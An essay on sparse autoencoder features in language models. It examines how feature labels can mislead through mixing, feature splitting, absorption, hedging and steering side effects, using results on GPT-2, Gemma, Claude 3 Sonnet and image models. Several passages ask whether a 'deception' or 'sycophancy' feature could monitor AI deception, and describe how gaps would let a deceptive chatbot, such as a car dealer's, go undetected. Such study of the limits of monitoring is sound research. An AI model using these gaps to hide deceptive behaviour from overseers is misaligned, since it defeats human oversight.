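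In a real mixture, the network itself stores several properties along one direction and uses other directions to distinguish them. The later layers should then respond to the shared direction differently depending on what else is active. If cats and cars share a direction, for example, the later layers should predict words about fur in one case and words about engines in the other. The combination would also be partly accidental, so a network trained from a different random start might well combine cats with something other than cars.

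If the SAE causes the mixing, the network has a separate direction for each of the two things, and the SAE has combined them into one feature. Training another SAE on the same activations, with a different random start or different settings, should then sometimes recover the separate directions, and steering with each should affect only one of the two things. Mixing that occurs only in weak activations, and disappears when they are set to zero, is also evidence that the SAE is the cause.

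If a feature represents a single category that has no name, it should affect later layers in the same way in every case. The category should also allow predictions about new cases, and finding the same grouping in other networks would be good evidence for it. Templeton and colleagues describe this kind of test on a feature whose category does have a name. The feature fires on a misspelled variable in a program, on division by zero, on text passed to a function that expects a number, and on the false assertion that 1 equals 2. These cases might seem unrelated to someone who had never programmed. The researchers guessed that the feature represented errors in code and checked that it did not fire on a misspelling in ordinary English. When they increased its activation on a correct program, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude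 gave the result the program would have produced without the bug.

The drinks feature from layer 18 may be a similar case. Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context for people to interpret, at least under its current label, because it fires on "cup of poison" and "drank poison". But coffee, wine and poison in these phrases are all things that somebody drinks. The steering results also fit this description, since the model's stated favorite drink became a glass of cold water at a coefficient of 5, and wine and beer at 10. "Something a person is drinking" covers these results better than "wine and coffee", and with that label the feature no longer seems to respond to unrelated things, though a few prompts do not prove that the label is right.

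The neuron that fires on contexts A and B is harder to classify. The network has no other way to tell A from B, so its later computation treats them as if they were one category. But combining A with C would have lowered the loss just as much. Checking whether the grouping recurs in other networks can help distinguish a grouping that training tends to produce from one that arose by chance. Bricken and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and found an Arabic-script feature in each, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activity.

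### How far the comparison with neurons reaches

Defenders of SAEs can reply that features, though imperfect, are still an improvement over neurons. Bricken and colleagues had one of the researchers blindly score features and neurons, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the scorer could not form a guess. They also asked a language model to predict, from a unit's description, which output tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

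The researchers then shuffled the network's weights and trained another SAE. Many of the new features fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained network's richer features therefore reflect something it had learned, as well as patterns in the text.

Features were also easier to interpret than neurons in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. But even a feature that is far easier to interpret than a typical neuron can have the wrong label.

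These comparisons are least informative about labels like "deception". The most detailed evidence that features have one meaning comes from contexts that a simple program can recognize, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues note that such a program would be hard to write even for text about fantasy games. Templeton and colleagues add that the more abstract a feature is, the harder it is to check whether it fires whenever it should.

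If a feature labeled "coffee" also fires on coffins, readers can easily see that it is mixed. A mixed feature is harder to notice when its label fits everything it fires on. For example, a feature that fired on tax fraud, stage magic, bluffing at poker and surprise parties could be labeled "deception", since people can use the word for all four. The network might still process them as four unrelated things that happen to share a direction, and someone reading the excerpts would have no reason to suspect it.

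## Feature splitting: one label becomes many in a larger dictionary

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one SAE feature when the dictionary is larger. A feature that fires on tax fraud, stage magic and surprise parties might split this way, and features that seem coherent also split. The network and its activations stay the same, and only the number of features available to describe them changes.

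### From one feature to many

Bricken and colleagues reported splitting in their one-layer network in 2023. One example is base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third, which took the researchers a while to work out, responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. One clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

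Nobody had looked for these distinctions, and at least one of them matters for predicting the next token. The tokenizer joins neighboring digits into a single token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another one. The digits feature therefore raises the probability of digits much less than the letters feature does.

Other features in the same network split by topic. The smallest dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest dictionary had a version for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and a version for abstract algebra that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

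Templeton and colleagues found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet too. Their dictionary of 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The narrower features were close to the original in direction. But the larger dictionaries also covered things that the smallest had missed. Both had a group of features for earthquakes, for example, while the smallest had no related features.

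Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, and their largest had only about 12 million that ever fired. Claude could list all the London boroughs, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The rebuilt activations may still represent the missing boroughs, because several broader features can together identify one thing. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

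Labels for mental states are harder to follow across dictionaries. The sycophantic-praise feature that Templeton and colleagues steered comes from their smallest dictionary. Their "yeah, me too" feature comes from the largest, which also has a feature for sarcastic praise. These are selected examples, so they don't show how one category divided. Templeton and colleagues also looked at the features surrounding one for inner conflict. Some concerned balancing tradeoffs, others opposing principles and legal conflict, and others, further away, emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. The English word "conflict" covers both a lawsuit and a guilty conscience, and a small enough dictionary might also have one feature for both.

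### Moving features between dictionaries

Researchers who hope to list everything a network represents would like the list to be unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs can provide such a list. The team trained eight SAEs on one layer of the small language model GPT-2, starting with 768 features and doubling the number each time up to 98,304.

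"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first uses SAE stitching, which adds a feature (a "latent" in the paper) from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations more accurately, the feature contributed information that was missing, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information, which is now counted twice, and the paper calls the feature a reconstruction latent.

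Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers classified the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Adding novel features tended to reduce the error. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3 with it, and that SAE did considerably worse than usual on text where the "make sure" feature was active.

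The researchers had to treat reconstruction latents differently, replacing the related features in the smaller SAE with the group from the larger one. These swaps usually reduced the number of features active on each token. By adding novel latents and swapping groups, the researchers could turn the SAE with 768 features into the one with 1,536, and continue step by step up to 12,288.

Every smaller SAE in this series is therefore incomplete, and nothing suggests that the largest is complete, because the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 features. The exact number of novel latents deserves less weight, since the threshold of 0.7 is a rule of thumb that the researchers had to lower to 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. But the basic result still means that failing to find a "deception" feature in a dictionary doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of deception, because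 the dictionary may be too small.

### Three colors and three shapes

Some reconstruction latents resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once. They look more like combinations of existing features than like pieces of one. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could come about with an imaginary network that represents colored shapes. It has one direction for each of three colors (red, green, blue) and one for each of three shapes (circle, square, triangle), and it represents a blue square as the sum of two directions:

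$$h = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}}$$

An SAE with six features can learn these six directions, so two features fire on each input. With nine features, an SAE can instead learn one feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one fires. *Tree SAE*, a 2026 paper on hierarchies of features, calls this feature composition.

The training loss is lower with the nine combinations. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty on activity. In the smaller dictionary, a blue square activates two features of strength 1 and length 1, for a penalty of 2λ. In the larger one, the blue-square feature adds u_blue + u_square, which has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. An encoder can easily detect the combination by using u_blue + u_square as the reading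 vector with a threshold of 1. A blue square then gives 2 − 1 = 1, while a blue circle or a red square gives 1 − 1 = 0.

The label "blue square" would then pass most tests. The feature fires on all blue squares and nothing else, so the detection claim is true. Adding its direction adds exactly what the network uses to represent a blue square, so the control claim is true as well. But if the later layers handle color and shape separately, the network has no category of blue squares, and the category claim is false. Someone who read only the nine labels couldn't know that.

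One can look for simpler parts by examining how the directions in a large dictionary relate to one another. For example, the blue-square direction plus the red-circle direction equals the blue-circle direction plus the red-square direction, because both sums contain the same two colors and the same two shapes. Nine unrelated directions would not satisfy this equation.

### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs from about four of its features. It explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions.

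Many of the results made sense. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for rugby yielded parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words beginning with R. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

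To test whether such breakdowns generally fit, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on the network's activations. When the researchers replaced each part with its closest match from that SAE, the meta-SAE reconstructed the directions only slightly less accurately. They conclude that features in larger SAEs are often combinations of features that a smaller SAE would learn.

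That seems right for many features, but it doesn't follow that the network assembles Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE left almost half of the variance unexplained, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, with a size that somebody chose and a penalty that favors few active parts, so we have no more reason to consider its 2,304 units basic than the features they came from. The multiple-choice test shows that the descriptions are related, but we would also expect that if the network had a separate direction for Einstein that happened to lie near those for scientists and Germany.

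A feature with a mental label, such as "sycophantic praise", might split in the same way into features for praise, exaggeration and speech addressed to a superior. If later layers used each of these separately, nothing in the network would correspond to sycophancy except that the three sometimes occur together.

Properties don't always combine as neatly as in the example of the colored shapes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reason that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain active when "yellow" comes before it. In a toy model with known properties, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way. In real language models, the researchers compared 200 nouns with and without up to five adjectives, and the changes in active features did not match people's sense of how much the object had changed. The SAE may have replaced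 general features with features for specific combinations, or the network itself may represent a yellow shovel differently from a plain one.

### What follows from the number of features

Researchers might find one feature for sycophancy in a dictionary of 1 million features and twelve in a dictionary of 34 million, including separate features for flattering rulers, overpraising poems and agreeing with a user's politics. The network would be the same in both cases, and the difference would come from the dictionary size, which the researchers chose. Unless there is a reason to think one size is right, we can't assume that the number of features or the boundaries between them reflect divisions in the network itself.

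Bricken and colleagues offered a possible reason, conjecturing that an SAE with unlimited room would return an idealized set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, the dictionary's exact size matters little, because a single sycophancy feature is a coarse summary of the twelve. But an SAE with unlimited room could also give every activation in its training data its own feature. It would then rebuild each activation perfectly with one active feature, while revealing nothing about how the network groups them. So the conjecture needs a way to tell when a dictionary is too large.

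*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests looking for features that persist as SAEs get larger. If a network builds its activations from basic parts, SAEs of increasing size should recover more of them, starting with the most common, and a part found by a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. The theory also predicts that large enough SAEs will recover a general feature together with its more specific versions. A sycophancy feature that persisted in this way would not depend on one choice of dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature did not persist after the first increase in size, since the three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary divided its tokens among them, although a much larger dictionary might recover it.

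Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one to suit the task. When they used one feature at a time to predict properties such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Size also matters to anyone who wants to remove a behavior, because turning off one feature labeled "sycophancy" in the larger dictionary of the invented example could leave eleven others in place.

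### Dogs and greyhounds

A general category can have subcategories. Someone who can tell a greyhound from a pug still has the category *dog* and uses it when expecting both to bark. Twelve narrower features are likewise compatible with a general category of sycophancy, as long as something in the network treats them alike. The eleven San Francisco features lie close to the original direction and probably have similar effects, which is some evidence that the network treats them alike. But twelve features that a researcher collected by searching the labels for flattery could point in quite different directions, in which case they would have only the English word in common.

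If splits correspond to subcategories, the features should behave like a hierarchy, with the general feature active whenever a specific one is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that process images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They compared six kinds of SAE, using 500,000 images to identify general features and their specific versions, and another 500,000 to check the result.

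In an ordinary SAE, about a third of the features fitted into such a hierarchy. The specific features were usually narrower than the general ones, and features under the same heading were similar to one another. But most of the hierarchies were only two levels deep, and the activations were inconsistent. When a general feature was active, its specific versions often weren't, and general features tended to be weaker when their specific versions were strong. Feature absorption is a related but more severe effect, in which the general feature doesn't activate at all. Building a hierarchy into the SAE in advance made the activations more consistent, but the supposedly specific features were then often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning.

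The groupings were recognizable but sometimes odd. A feature for birds had roosters, hens and angels beneath it, presumably because angels have wings. A feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The researchers attribute this to the image model's training on captions, since "pool" is one word with two meanings. If they are right, the English word helped to create the category, and "pool" is an accurate label for it even though a sensible classification of objects would separate swimming pools from billiard tables. Something similar could happen with "deception" in a model trained on text. That would be evidence that the label describes the network accurately, but not that it is useful for detecting lies.

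The results were similar for three different image models, so Grandien and colleagues blamed SAE training rather than the models' representations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a compatible mathematical argument that feature splitting probably isn't evidence against neural networks encoding hierarchies, because the method will split a hierarchy even when the network has one.

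### A different random start

The random numbers that training starts from affect which features appear, as does dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in those numbers. They paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of another, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors.

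Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, so adding features did not make the SAEs converge on one list.

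A feature found in only one SAE can have a convincing label. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for predicting where it fired. The most similar feature in another SAE fired on characters embedded in longer words. So a label's high score doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature.

These figures depend heavily on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features when they compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. They confirmed that SAEs trained with an activity penalty, like the one described earlier, agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do.

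In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often a feature from one SAE had a match in the other 95. The average was about 75%. Many "stable" features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group of "unstable" ones almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

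This is reassuring for labels that refer to meanings, although the study doesn't report on features for sycophancy or deception. The study also explains part of the disagreement between SAEs. The unstable features of different SAEs covered roughly the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions varied. Similarly, any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel are enough to describe every point in it. Suppose one SAE has a feature for praise and another for agreement, while a second SAE has a feature for praise combined with agreement and another for praise combined with disagreement. Both can rebuild a reply that praises and agrees with the user, but only the second has a feature that anyone would label "sycophancy".

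### The dictionary and the network

The other reply to the argument from size is that splitting happens in the dictionary, and training another SAE on a network's activations doesn't change which categories the network has. Splitting therefore can't show that a language model lacks a category of sycophancy, just as disagreement between SAEs trained from different random starts can't show that it lacks a category of country names.

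This reply is correct, but it also removes a common reason for believing in a label. If splitting is no evidence against a category because the SAE could have caused it, then a single tidy feature at some dictionary size is only weak evidence for a category, for the same reason. Checking that a feature persists across dictionary sizes and random starts helps rule out accidents of training, but not combinations that the loss reliably favors. For example, every SAE with nine features might memorize the same nine colored shapes.

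To find out whether a split reflects the network, researchers have to examine how later layers use the narrower features. Shi and colleagues note that a split may improve the training loss without recovering anything new, and for a split reported in GPT-2, they found no study showing that the resulting features have distinct causal roles. Bricken and colleagues' versions of "the" raise the probability of different words, which is some evidence. But a blue-square feature and a blue-circle feature would also have different effects on the output in a network that represented color and shape only separately. Stronger evidence would be an effect of the combination beyond the separate effects of its parts. For sycophancy, that could be a change in later layers that occurs when praise and agreement appear together and that neither produces alone.

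## Feature absorption: exceptions a label does not mention

A larger dictionary can also keep a general feature alongside the narrower ones but leave gaps in what the general feature covers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for Asia and India. Although India is in Asia, the Asia feature may not fire on mentions of India. The accurate label would then be "Asia except India", but a researcher who reads the texts on which the feature fires will probably write "Asia".

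Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They worked out why training produces it, then found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

### Why a gap lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues first used artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. They defined four features, each with a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and built each activation by adding the directions of the features present. The first feature was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly.

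The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did, still in 5% of activations. "Starts with S" and "short" are related in this way, because the word "short" always starts with S, but a word that starts with S may not be "short". The first feature is the parent, with direction p, and the second is the child, with direction c. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but not this pair. The SAE's feature for the parent added the right direction, p, but fired only when the child was absent. Its feature for the child fired whenever the child was present, and added p + c.

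An encoder can easily produce such a gap. With the reading vector p − c, an activation that contains only the parent gives 1, and one that contains both gives 1 − 1 = 0. The rebuilt activation is still correct because the child feature supplies the missing p. Only the penalty on activity changes, because one feature with a direction of length √2 replaces two with directions of length 1, as with the blue square.

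| | Penalty for parent alone (20% of activations) | Penalty for parent and child (5%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.20 · 1 + 0.05 · 2 = 0.30 |
| With absorption | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.20 · 1 + 0.05 · √2 ≈ 0.27 |

Absorption cuts the pair's penalty by about a tenth without making the reconstruction any worse, so it lowers the loss for any λ above zero. Chanin and colleagues prove a version in which the penalty ignores the length of the decoder directions, and there the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty, but by less. If the parent feature fires at half strength and the child feature adds c + ½p, the penalty for an activation with both is about 1.62. Training can therefore move from the correct solution to the absorbed one while the loss falls steadily. Absorption also lowers the loss more when the special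 case is common.

Partial gaps appeared when the parent's strength varied. The child feature adds a fixed amount of p, so the parent feature sometimes fired weakly to make up the difference. With the child present, it fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and not at all when that strength was 0.75. A partial gap can also appear when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Discarding weak activations as noise could turn some of these partial gaps into complete ones.

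### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, using words that start with a given letter. They gave the model a few solved examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to that probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind.

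In one layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 was the best match for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases that the feature catches, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Feature 1085 fired instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

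Feature 1085 looks like a feature for one word, but its decoder direction also points slightly towards S. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. On "short", it was about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as feature 6510 usually does.

That calculation doesn't show that the model uses this part of feature 1085, so the researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. As a control, they first took out the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe direction, and removing the rest then had no significant effect. The later layers were therefore using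 the S direction to spell "short", even though the feature people would label "starts with S" was inactive.

### Harmless splits and measured rates

Feature splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. In an SAE on layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each has a simple label without exceptions, and together they cover the letter. They detected such splits by building a classifier from the single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. For L, the second feature raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further one added less than 0.01. When absorption leaves a gap at "short", the gap is harder to repair, because the feature that fills it covers only that word, and the label "starts with S" doesn't show which words are missing.

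To measure absorption, the researchers collected all the features into which a letter had split and looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature pointed at least slightly along the probe direction and removing it had a much larger effect than removing any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer features active per token. Changing these settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the researchers trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

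These rates are probably too low, since the test misses partial gaps and cases where several features fill a gap together. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it writes its answer. SAEBench later replaced the removal experiment with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used the SAEBench version and reported a rate of 0.49 for an SAE with 65,536 features, of which about 40 were active per token. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 rates, but it suggests that absorption can be frequent.

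### Nested dictionaries and what they cost

Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a category based on meaning, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own feature.

Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary consisted of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors:

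$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

Here ĥ_m is the activation rebuilt from only the first m features. A rule that fixes the average number of active features replaces the penalty. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the feature for female words but not the one for "Lily". If the female-words feature did not fire on "Lily", no other feature in that dictionary could supply the missing direction, and the dictionary's error would rise. In a Matryoshka SAE for the same small model, a feature for female words kept firing on "Lily".

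On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. It used one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE split each letter across three. The share of variance explained dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. These drawbacks are small for such a large improvement, but there is also a different distortion that these figures don't measure.

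Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, examined what happens when a dictionary has too few features. Suppose an SAE has a single feature, and the parent and child from the earlier example occur at the same frequencies as before. Ideally the feature would represent the parent and ignore the child. With p as both its reading and its writing vector, it misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. With 0.97p + 0.23c, the error is only about 0.038 (leaving the offsets and the penalty aside). The reconstruction is then slightly wrong when the parent occurs alone, but much closer to correct when the rarer combination occurs. The SAE the researchers trained also mixed in the child, at about a quarter of the parent's share. They call this feature hedging. A stronger penalty on activity doesn't prevent it here, because the mixed feature fires no more often than a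 clean one would.

Hedging requires only that two underlying features be correlated, which is probably normal in a language model. To measure it, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They moved most in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, and still moved at 65,536, the largest size tested. A small dictionary might therefore have a "deception" feature that includes a little of whatever often accompanies deception in text, such as money or crime, while a large one might have a "deception" feature that fails to activate on some deceptive text.

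The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, which causes hedging. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent feature's reading vector and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can cancel. The researchers tried to balance them by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example with three equally common children, the errors canceled almost exactly, but when the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all three. On Gemma 2 2B, an intermediate weighting beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, though the researchers expect some of both errors to remain.

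Grandien and colleagues found that, in the image models they studied, Matryoshka training reduced how often general features failed to activate, but strong specific features could still weaken their activations. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

Some recent work uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, the general direction replaces the specific ones, so that an SAE has a feature for fruit but none for apples or pears. They assume a fixed cost λ for each active feature. If *k* specific properties are present at once, representing each separately costs λ*k*. A single feature for the general direction costs λ plus an error of α²*k*, where α measures how much each property differs from the general direction. The single feature is at least as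 cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This cannot happen when only one property is present, as with a single word like "short". But a passage may flatter, threaten and lie at once, and a sparse enough SAE might represent it with one feature for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the threshold on artificial data. Their evidence from a real model, Pythia 160M, is less direct because it concerns how closely decoder directions match families of nouns.

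### What a gap in "deception" would look like

Suppose a language model has one underlying feature for deception in general and another for misleading sales pitches, which are common in web text. A large dictionary could then have a "deception" feature that fires on perjury, forged letters and double agents, but not on sales pitches. Its top-activating examples and weaker activations would all involve deception. If sales pitches made up 5% of the deceptive texts in a test set, the feature could still detect the other 95%. But it would detect nothing on the car dealer's chatbot from the earlier example, where every falsehood helps to sell a car. Common kinds of deception are the most likely to be missed this way, because absorbing a common case increases sparsity more and because a rare case may have no SAE feature of its own.

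Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behavior as something a detector would need to track fully, but they measured absorption only on first letters. Applying their results to a "deception" feature is therefore an inference. Unlike a word's first letter, whether a text is deceptive depends partly on its context, so the rates for letters are a poor guide to how often a "deception" feature would miss deceptive text.

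The inference also assumes that the model has a general feature for deception. If the model processes sales pitches and perjury separately, a feature that does not fire on sales pitches has no gap, and the label is wrong. The experiment on "short" suggests a way to tell these cases apart. Researchers could find the feature that fires on misleading sales pitches, remove its component along the "deception" direction, and see whether the model behaves differently. If this had much the same effect as removing the whole feature, the later layers would be using that direction for sales pitches too, as they used the S direction for "short". That would support the category claim despite the gap in the SAE feature.

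In the artificial example, the gap affects only the encoder. The parent feature's decoder direction is still p, and an activation has the same component along p whether or not the child is present. One could therefore detect the parent by measuring the activation along p instead of checking whether the feature fires, although overlapping directions would make this less reliable in a real network. One could also use a linear probe, and probes identified first letters better than any Gemma Scope feature did. But training a probe for deception requires examples already labeled correctly.

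The same distinction matters for changing behavior. Setting the "deception" feature to zero would have no effect on a sales pitch where it was already inactive, but subtracting its decoder direction could. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name the wrong first letter of a word by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and activating another letter's feature. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain part of this, but they did not test for it.

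## What steering a labelled feature changes besides the labelled behaviour

Researchers often use steering to confirm a label. Top-activating examples show that a feature and a topic occur together, but the model might not use the feature. Changing the feature while the model runs can show whether it does. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that even researchers using correlational methods, such as SAEs, often rely on interventions as the final test of whether a feature is meaningful.

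A change that fits the label usually fits other labels too, as when the "coff" feature turned a margarita into coffee, so it isn't enough to support the label. Suppose a direction labeled "pessimism" makes a model predict that a new restaurant will fail. The effect has to be specific to support that label. If the model also becomes rude to the user, "hostility" may be the better word. The effect should also grow with the steering coefficient and reverse when the coefficient is negative, at least while the model still writes normally. A different direction of the same size shouldn't produce the same effect. Any large disturbance might, for example, shorten replies, which might leave out the hopeful part.

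The usual control is to steer along a random direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane that contains a direction for refusal. Using a plane made of two random directions instead had little or no effect on five of the six models, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The random change has to be the same size as the original one, because larger changes tend to do more damage in any direction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the size separately at every token position. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses a related control, rescaling the steered activation to its original length so that only its direction changes.

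### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic attempts to measure the effects of steering. The researchers chose 29 features from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them with labels about social bias, political views or neutrality. They steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge, social bias and political opinion.

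For all 29 features, scores on the knowledge tests changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. For example, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, steered a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" and asked Claude to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female-dominated profession. At 12, it ignored the request and talked about men in elementary teaching.

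Within the usable range, many effects matched the labels. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% (the study appears to mean percentage points). A feature labelled "multiple perspectives" lowered scores for all nine kinds of social bias in one test, without making the answers less accurate.

But the same anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9%. The gender-bias feature raised the age-bias score by 13%, more than the 10% by which it raised the gender-bias score. Its label might also lead readers to expect it to reduce bias. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have overemphasized gender in its answers, and adds that automatically written labels describe the topic of a text but not which way a feature will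 push the model.

Anthropic concludes that there is a disconnect between the contexts in which a feature fires and the behavior it produces. The researchers selected features by their contexts, which doesn't guarantee that steering with them will have matching effects. An SAE detects a feature with an encoder vector and reconstructs it with a separate decoder vector, and training doesn't test how later layers respond when an unusually large amount of the decoder vector is added.

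Not every effect outside a label is a fault of the feature, however. Durmus and colleagues also tried plain instructions. When they told Claude to generally oppose abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it to generally support abortion rights. So abortion views affected immigration answers without any steering, presumably because the two opinions often go together in the text Claude learned from. (The pattern wasn't tidy. An instruction to support abortion rights strongly gave 41%.)

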